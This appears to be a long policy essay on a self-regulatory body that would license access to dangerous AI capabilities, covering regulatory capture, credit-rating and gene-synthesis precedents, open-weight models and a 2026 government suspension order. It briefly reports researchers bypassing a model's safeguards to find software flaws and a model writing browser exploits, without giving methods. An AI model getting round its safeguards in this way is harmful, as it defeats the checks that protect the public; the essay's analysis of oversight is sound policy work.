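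Outside data is probably the most useful condition and the one the body could do most to bring about. The body's own system could record each time a developer checked a user's licence. The developer's logs should show about as many sessions with the restricted capability as the body recorded checks. A large gap would need explaining, as would a gap between Madoff's reported trades and outside records. A developer that skipped the check and left the session out of its logs would create no gap, so the body would still have to send in test buyers without licences.

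Penalty counts will be nearly useless for judging such a body. FINRA barred or suspended 0.67 people per 1,000 in 2025. At that rate, a body with 10,000 licensees would punish about seven a year, and chance alone could move the number anywhere from two to twelve, which would make it impossible to tell whether enforcement was slackening. Fake applications, like those for testing developers' vetting, would be a better measure because the tester knows which ones should be rejected. If the supervising agency submitted 500 a year and a tenth were approved, the true failure rate would probably be within three percentage points of 10%. The agency would have to run the tests itself and publish the results, because a body that designed its own tests could make them easy to pass.

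## How such bodies are captured, and what counters it

A licensing body can detect and punish breaches and still decide applications in ways that suit its members, though this is difficult to prove. After FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, it labelled none in the first year. A consultancy that works with securities litigators found at least 13 it thought deserved the label, according to Fortune (2026). FINRA's inaction suited those brokerages, but it could have come from slowness or caution as easily as from industry pressure.

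### What it takes to prove capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can do things for an industry that its companies cannot, such as keeping out new competitors or holding back substitutes. Companies gain a lot from these favours and can repay politicians with money and votes, while each consumer loses too little from the favours to make organizing against them worthwhile. Stigler therefore expected industries to obtain regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit. Occupational licensing was one of his main examples.

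Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects. A safety rule may help large companies because small ones cannot afford to comply, but that does not show that large companies wrote it. Scholars have also relied on weak historical evidence. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because it would increasingly adopt the railroads' views. Writers have since quoted the letter as proof of capture, although it shows only what one lawyer predicted.

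Carpenter and Moss's own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, requires a repeated shift away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove capture, a critic must therefore:

- say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
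- show that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the move

Engstrom (2013) points out that any claim of capture compares the actual policy with one that nobody adopted. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for the public interest in the statutes Congress has passed. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, so a regulator can favor an industry somewhat and still do some good.

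FINRA's missing labels meet at most the first two conditions, but a scandal at its predecessor comes much closer to meeting all three. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers belonged to the association that was supposed to police them. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had seen warning signs years earlier, failed to act on them properly, and let the dealers influence its work too much.

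Complaints alone are poor evidence of capture, because people who lose a dispute tend to blame it. *Regulatory Capture's Self‑Serving Application* (2022) tested this on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Interest groups given a common definition of capture still disagreed about whether the same process met it, and groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say that it did. An AI licensing body would hear such complaints from refused applicants and from developers who had lost a sale. Congress could make these complaints easier to judge by stating in the statute which harms the licences should prevent and how much wrongful refusal is acceptable.

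### The dentists and the teeth-whiteners

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less, often from kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the state's Board of Dental Examiners, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The law required six of the board's eight members to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during this period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

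A dentist on the board ran the investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer representative took part. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists who whitened teeth, and their suppliers, to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, although the statute did not mention whitening. The board also suggested that malls consider expelling the whitening kiosks, and the non-dentists left the market. The board could instead have gone to court or proposed a formal rule, which an independent state commission would have reviewed.

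The FTC ruled that the board had broken antitrust law and noted ample evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board replied that it was a state agency and that antitrust law does not restrict what a state does as a sovereign.

The Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). When people active in a market control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only if the state has clearly chosen to restrict competition and actively supervises how the board does so. Without accusing the dentists of bad faith, the majority reasoned that people in their position can confuse their own interests with the state's, whatever the state calls their board.

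Active supervision requires a supervisor that examines the substance of a decision, can veto or change it, and does not itself participate in the market. An unused power to intervene is not enough.

Justice Alito argued in dissent that a state agency is part of the state, however badly it behaves. He also asked why the Court should worry only about active practitioners when industries can capture officials in many other ways. For example, an official who hopes for a job at an AI company would not count as an active practitioner under the majority's test. But that test is easier to apply than Carpenter and Moss's, which requires proof that someone captured the board. A court only has to check whether active practitioners control the board and whether someone else reviews its decisions.

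The ruling would apply directly if a state such as California let developers run a licensing board. A federal SRO would instead rely on the doctrine in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), where the Supreme Court held that securities law displaces antitrust law when the two clearly conflict, partly because the SEC had power over the conduct and used it. An AI body would therefore be safest if officials actually reviewed its refusals, which is another reason to have an official sign each contested one. The body should also avoid the dental board's informal methods. A quiet warning to developers about a customer it has not formally refused would resemble the board's letters to the malls.

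### Who sits on licensing boards, and how they decide

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, surveyed state licensing boards in *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) and found that the law requires most of them, like the dental board, to have a majority of members from the profession they regulate.

*The Licensing Racket* (2025) draws on observation of board meetings, many of them in Tennessee, and interviews with board members and applicants. It describes boards made up mostly of part-time volunteers who identified with their profession and had few resources for investigating serious cases. Tennessee's board for alarm contractors received many consumer complaints about bad installations and high-pressure selling, but it was ten times as likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work as on one about quality or safety. Health care boards gave second chances to doctors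 and nurses who had seriously harmed patients.

Some of the difference at the alarm board may be innocent, because it is easier to prove that someone lacks a licence than that an alarm is badly installed. Allensworth's closest observations also come largely from one state. But the dental case and the medical boards' weak record on doctors whom hospitals had removed also suggest that the same board can be too strict with outsiders and too lenient with colleagues.

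A dentist gains little when the board licenses another dentist, but an AI developer would gain a customer when the licensing body approves an applicant. The developer's interest in each decision would therefore depend on who is applying.

### Too much access or too little

A simple calculation shows how different interests would change the decisions. Let p be the chance that an applicant is malicious, a the harm from admitting a malicious applicant, and r the harm from refusing an honest one. Approving does less expected harm than refusing when pa is less than (1 − p)r, which means when

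p < r/(r + a)

Suppose admitting a malicious applicant is 1,000 times as bad for the public as refusing an honest one. A developer that wants the sale bears only part of the harm from misuse, so its ratio might be 100. An official who would lose their career over a bad approval might act as if the ratio were 10,000.

| Whose interests decide | Ratio of a to r | Refuse if the chance of malice is above |
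|---|---|---|
| The public | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A developer that wants the sale | 100 | 1% |
| An official who fears blame | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| A developer that competes with the applicant | r is negative, because refusal is a gain | 0% |

On these figures, an applicant with a 0.5 percent chance of being malicious should be refused, but the developer that wants the sale would approve the application. The fearful official would refuse an applicant with a 0.05 percent chance of being malicious, whom the public would want to admit. The competing developer would refuse even an applicant who was certainly honest.

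Under economist Clare Leaver's "minimal squawk" hypothesis, which Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes, officials who care about their careers distort decisions to avoid public criticism. Companies complain when a regulator treats them harshly but keep quiet when it treats them too generously, so a regulator that fears criticism may become generous. In AI licensing, the loudest complaints would probably follow an attack by someone the body had approved. The same fear could therefore make officials harsh with small applicants such as freelancers, whose refusal would attract little attention, and lenient with large ones such as banks, which could call a senator if refused.

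Rivalry could also shape the criteria. Developers might propose insurance or staffing requirements that their largest customers already meet but a competing start-up does not. In *Fear Itself*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Wilkins (2026) warns that companies can use safety to shield themselves from competitors. A strict rule may still be right, so the body should have to show what danger the rule reduces.

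These biases can cancel out in the totals. Suppose a neutral panel would refuse 5 percent of each group below, and the body favours large customers at the expense of members' rivals and critics.

| Applicants | Number | Refused by a neutral panel | Refused by a biased body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large customers | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Rivals and critics of members | 1,000 | 50 | 130 |
| Everyone else | 7,000 | 350 | 350 |
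| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |

Both bodies refuse exactly 5 percent overall, but the biased one admits 80 large customers it should have refused and refuses 80 rivals and critics it should have admitted. Defining capture only as leniency would miss the wrongful refusals, and looking only at the overall refusal rate would miss both kinds of error.

### Would competing licensors do better?

One alternative is to have several private licensors, so that no single body controls access. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a version of this for regulating AI companies. The government sets the results that regulation must achieve and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best way to achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators. The proposal differs from self-regulation because the government, not the industry,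 chooses the goals.

The government might require each access licensor to catch at least 90 percent of fake malicious applications and wrongly refuse no more than 5 percent of honest ones. Each licensor could then choose its own methods, such as calling laboratories or checking public records.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which government authorizes private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The proposal allows several certifiers with different methods and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

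His plan certifies developers, not their customers, but it bears on access because the standard could require developers to vet customers carefully. However, a developer that is no longer liable for its customers' misuse has less reason to check them, so the certifier would have to replace the lost incentive. Developers would at least have a reason to choose a careful certifier if a certifier's carelessness ended the protection of every developer it had certified.

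Credit-rating agencies show what can go wrong when the regulated company chooses who evaluates it. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the companies issuing the bonds have mostly paid for the grades. US rules also required many investors to hold highly rated bonds, so a good grade was valuable even if it was wrong. According to the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. It later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006.

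More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that where Fitch, a third agency, took more of the market from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, those two agencies' ratings rose and became less useful for predicting default. Clark and Hadfield also treat the rating agencies as a warning, and discuss market design as a way to limit capture and collusion.

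Applicants for AI access would have the same reason to look for a lenient reviewer as bond issuers have when choosing a rating agency, and developers that wanted sales would help them find one. The supervising agency could prevent this by assigning each application to a reviewer at random. Congress considered a similar arrangement for some credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis but left the decision to the SEC, which never adopted it.

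Random assignment would also let the agency compare licensors. If two licensors each received 5,000 applications drawn at random from the same pool, and one refused 5 percent while the other refused 8 percent, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. At least one of them would be making mistakes, though the agency would need to recheck the files to find out which. It could then give more applications to the more accurate licensor. Random assignment seems better than letting applicants choose, but two sets of reviewers and security systems would cost more than one, and the licensors could still share a fear of blame.

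### The critics, and the reply that agencies are captured too

Steele (2026), also writing for the Roosevelt Institute, accepts a narrow role for SROs as one part of AI regulation, but never the whole. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, he worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

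Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, makes a related case at the Brookings Institution. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he considers how to make AI labs' decisions serve the public interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the White House accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

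These objections are strongest against voluntary schemes such as the accord and SAFA. A supervised SRO would address part of Wheeler's complaint, since an agency could reject its rules. It would not fully address Steele's, because an agency that relied on developers' expertise might unknowingly approve rules that protected the developers.

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an essay in favour of an SRO, concedes the risk of capture but argues that every regulatory scheme faces it, including the present one. On its account, technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and an SRO would replace this with a formal process in which the government and outsiders have a role. The essay is too hopeful about replacing lobbying, since companies with seats on the SRO's board could still lobby Congress and the supervising agency.

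Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, warns that a new AI agency would answer to the president, as existing agencies do after *Trump v. Slaughter*. He prefers a body like the board that sets international accounting standards. That board began as a professional club, but in 2001 it separated from the industry that funded it. Its members had to leave their accounting firms and work only for the board, and a separate foundation paid them. Securities regulators later gained a veto over who could join, but no other power over the board.

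Agencies can be captured too, but that does not settle whether an SRO would be better. An SRO should be compared with what would happen without one. Today each developer vets its own customers, with the same interest in sales, fear of scandal and dislike of rivals that could bias an SRO, and outsiders cannot overrule it. A moderately biased SRO with published rules and appeals could be an improvement for most applicants. It could be worse for a developer's rivals and critics, because one biased refusal would shut them out everywhere, whereas now they can try another company.

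### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Independent majorities.** The dental board's single consumer representative took no part in the investigation, so one outside seat achieves little. A majority can at least outvote the industry, and FINRA's predecessor had to give non-industry governors more power after the Nasdaq scandal. But FINRA still missed the Madoff and Stanford frauds, and independent governors cannot correct problems that staff don't report to them.

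An independent majority can also be temporary. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board. At a House hearing in March, an investor advocate had already criticized FINRA's rulebook overhaul as a path towards "securities industry appeasement", according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Neither proves capture, but Congress should write an AI body's independent majority into the statute, so that the body and its supervising agency cannot remove it by themselves.

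Full separation from industry does not guarantee independence either. The US accounting board had full-time members with no outside employer when it proposed in 1993 that companies count stock options as an expense. Companies lobbied hard, the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the idea, and the board backed down and did not impose the rule until 2004.

The best evidence on outside audits and on separating a body's funding from its decisions comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and engineers rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely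 that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. It still supports paying for AI vetting from a levy, having the supervising agency choose the auditors, and rechecking some of their work. An auditor that the licensing body could hire and dismiss would be in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the experiment.

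Publishing refusal statistics costs little, but there is little direct evidence that it prevents capture, and publishing the wrong statistics could make decisions worse. The FDA has deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs it approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. An AI licensing body that published only how quickly it makes decisions might rush approvals in the same way. It should also publish refusals by type of applicant and the results of its test applications.

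In a small group, a high refusal rate may be due to chance. A neutral panel that refuses 5 percent of applicants would refuse four or more of 30 known critics of developers about 6 percent of the time. Refusal rates may also differ between groups for good reasons, such as weaker computer security in one of them. The supervising agency could deal with both problems by submitting pairs of invented applications that are identical except that one applicant works for a member's competitor. If the body refused 10 of the 200 ordinary applicants and 26 of the 200 who worked for competitors, chance would probably not explain the difference.

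**Cooling-off periods** bar officials from working for the companies they regulated until some time has passed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and to other firms they might have wanted to join. The parallel with licensing staff is close, since the examiners also decided individual applications. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had, on average, been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show off their skill. Both studies examine how the prospect of a future job affects officials' decisions, and neither tests the effect of a cooling-off period.

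A ban could also drive away the experts an SRO is supposed to attract. An engineer who could earn $1 million a year might refuse a job that barred them from working for any major developer for two years after leaving. Most application reviewers would not be such engineers, so the body could apply a one-year ban to them and pay part of their salary during it. The ban should cover large licensees as well as developers, because a reviewer might also hope for a job at a licensee such as a bank. For engineers on technical committees, it may be enough to keep them away from individual applications.

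None of these measures would reveal a developer's private call to a reviewer about a rival's application. The body should have to record every such contact in the applicant's file, and the outside auditor should compare those records with the reviewers' phone and email logs.

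## Open-weight models, non-members and applicants abroad

Even a self-regulatory organization free of regulatory capture can stop only its own members from serving an applicant. A refused applicant may be able to download an open-weight model with similar abilities or buy access from a non-member developer. Honest applicants in other countries, meanwhile, may have nowhere to get a licence.

### How long a restriction lasts

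Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot cut off their access or stop them from removing its safeguards. Refusing a determined applicant therefore keeps a capability from them only until an open-weight model has it.

Recent measurements of that delay range from two to ten months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

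Open models seem to lag further in cyber work. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and found a gap of six to seven months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two groups used different tests, so the later figure does not mean the gap has widened again.

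Open-weight models may be further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, so they can't be used to estimate how long a restriction would remain effective in biology.

Open models can already do some of the work that the two penetration testers wanted a licence for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

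AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. If the gap is six months, vetting an applicant for two weeks uses up about a thirteenth of it, and vetting for three months uses up half. If the licensing body took 11 months to write rules for a new cyber capability, as NERC did for its quickest recent standard, an open model would probably have that capability before the rules were finished.

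The body should therefore reconsider each restriction whenever a strong open model comes out. If the open model already lets a malicious applicant do four-fifths of the damage, approving that applicant adds only the remaining fifth. An honest applicant can use the open model too, so a wrongful refusal also does only a fifth as much harm. The level of suspicion that justifies a refusal stays the same, but each correct decision is worth much less, and eventually the burden of the checks outweighs their benefit. That point may come sooner if honest applicants cannot use the substitute. For example, a bank's lawyers might forbid a Chinese model that a criminal would readily use.

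### Developers that do not take part

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor or control AI models while people are using them. Companies already run the basic technology for 15 of these. But the controls work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not too skilled, and none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A voluntary body can count on cooperation only from its members, so its controls do not reach non-members. Ansari also warns that rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies would leave the use of open-weight models ungoverned.

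Thomas proposes that Congress bar cloud hosts, companies that resell access to models, and companies that build products on them from offering a foreign model until the SRO has certified the version they sell. Foreign developers would have to meet the rules but would get no vote. The supervising agency would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed its tests, and American companies could deploy only the open-weight models on it.

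Thomas's registry would control which models a company may offer, but not who may use them. To license users as well, the law would have to require hosts to check that a user holds an access licence before running an open model with a restricted capability for that user.

| Where a refused applicant might go | Voluntary body | Law binding US developers | Law also binding US hosts and resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
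| A member's own service | Refusal holds if the member agrees | Refusal holds | Refusal holds |
| A US developer that has not joined | No effect | Refusal holds | Refusal holds |
| An open-weight model on a US cloud | No effect | No effect | Refusal holds |
| A foreign service bought directly | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| An open-weight model on the applicant's own computers | No effect | No effect | No effect |

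Thomas concedes that a determined user will get around any block, and expects the law to cover businesses better than individuals. The law could still delay access, because the largest open models need expensive servers that many people would have to rent. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best models within a year. Requiring cloud hosts to comply might therefore extend a six-month delay towards a year for someone working at home. It would do little against a criminal group that owns servers or rents them abroad.

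Congress could go further and ban American companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it. A purely American ban would have removed Amazon Ergo but left the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro available. It would also have hurt defenders, who use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

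### How gene synthesis companies screen their customers

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, so a customer could order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Three years later, five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to follow a common protocol for checking both the DNA sequence and the customer. The consortium had 23 members by 2022. To join, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but it did not have to pass another test afterwards.

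NTI, the nonprofit behind the framework for biological AI tools, estimates that the consortium's members have 80 percent of the world market and that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. But when the consortium began, the trade magazine GEN reported that the five founding members already made 80 percent of all synthesized genes. Either the new members only kept pace with the industry's growth, or people are still repeating an old number. Either way, there is no sign that voluntary membership has reached the remaining fifth.

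*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets a target for 2030 of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers. The remaining suppliers, up to a fifth, pose more risk than their share suggests, because a malicious customer who knows which ones don't screen can go straight to one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep bad actors from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. An AI self-regulatory organization could not hide its gaps this way, because anyone can look up which open-weight model scores best.

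On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter US screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded life sciences researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 18 years after the consortium was founded.

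The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a supplier that serves only them can still save money by not screening. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, were pending in November, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into a law that covers every supplier. Britain published screening guidance in 2024, and the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty.

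An AI body could use federal money in the same way. The government could require universities and contractors to buy restricted capabilities only from companies that check licences. This would reach some non-members before Congress passed a law, but it would not affect criminals who have no federal funding.

The new policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorized. No comparable control exists for open-weight models, but someone who gets the design of a virus from a downloaded model still needs the DNA. Screening every DNA order would therefore give some protection against people an AI licensing body cannot reach.

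### The order of June 2026

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticizes the government's letter for not explaining the security concern in any detail.

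The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic cut off its American customers too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

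On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of US organizations. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. Officials themselves were now in effect licensing users. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objecting: "No law. No process. No oversight."

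The Commerce Department withdrew its order on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it confirmed that exports and deemed exports of the two models no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its partners abroad.

The suspension also hurt defenders in the United States. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 54 security professionals called it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. On 16 June, four days into the suspension, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic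 had released in February. Most defenders had not fallen behind GLM-5.2, because they could still use the newer Opus 4.8. The suspension most hurt the few who had been using Mythos 5.

A licensing body could have made the order less disruptive by recording each licensee's nationality and location, so that a developer could suspend access only for the people the order covered. The same records would make it easier for a government to exclude foreigners, so the law should specify who may order such an exclusion and for how long.

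### Is nationality a good reason to refuse?

There is a real security case for excluding some foreigners. A US body may be unable to check their criminal records or call their employers, and US prosecutors may be unable to reach them after a breach. Their governments might also force them to hand over access, which is one reason for NIH's ban on institutions in six countries.

Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 applicants are foreign nationals, including 6 of the 10 malicious ones. As before, vetting catches 80 percent of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5 percent of honest ones. Banning all foreign applicants would stop about one more malicious applicant but turn away about 2,840 honest ones whom vetting would have approved. If admitting a malicious applicant is 1,000 times as harmful as refusing an honest one, the ban does more harm than good.

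On these numbers, a ban becomes worthwhile if vetting catches fewer than about 53 percent of malicious foreigners. A rate that low is quite possible for spies whose intelligence agency has given them real jobs and clean records. But such an agency could also get around a ban by recruiting an American or stealing a login, and it could run an open-weight model on its own servers more easily than most.

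Defenders who are refused access also protect people outside their own countries. Hospitals in Kenya and Ohio may run the same software, so a flaw that a Kenyan researcher reports can be fixed in Ohio before criminals use it. I would therefore reject a ban on all foreign nationals. A short published list of excluded countries, limited to those whose governments are likely to seize access, is easier to defend, provided it applies only to the most dangerous tier and lets individuals apply for an exception.

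### Recognizing licences from other countries

National bodies could vet their own residents and accept one another's licences. A Kenyan body could check a Nairobi hospital's security team much better than an American one could. Thomas and Google favour a similar arrangement for models, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals.

Malicious applicants may apply in whichever country is most lenient. Each licensing body should therefore accept only people who live or work in its own country, and tell the other bodies whom it has refused. The bodies could also send one another fake applications, and stop recognizing the licences of any body that approves too many of them.

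A single international register that made all the decisions would prevent this shopping around and would serve countries too small to run their own body. But governments would have to agree on who is dangerous, and they seldom share the intelligence behind such judgements. Some would try to get dissidents refused. In June the US government would not let even Anthropic's own foreign employees use Fable 5, so it is unlikely to let an international panel decide who may use American models to write exploits.

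A more realistic arrangement would leave decisions to national bodies and use a shared register only to show whether a licence is still valid. Developers would check the register each time a licensee signed in, so a licence withdrawn in one country would stop working everywhere within hours. Applicants from countries without a licensing body could apply to one abroad, with a local university or hospital vouching for them. Applicants in danger from their own government might have nobody at home they could safely ask, so the body should also accept references from colleagues in other countries.
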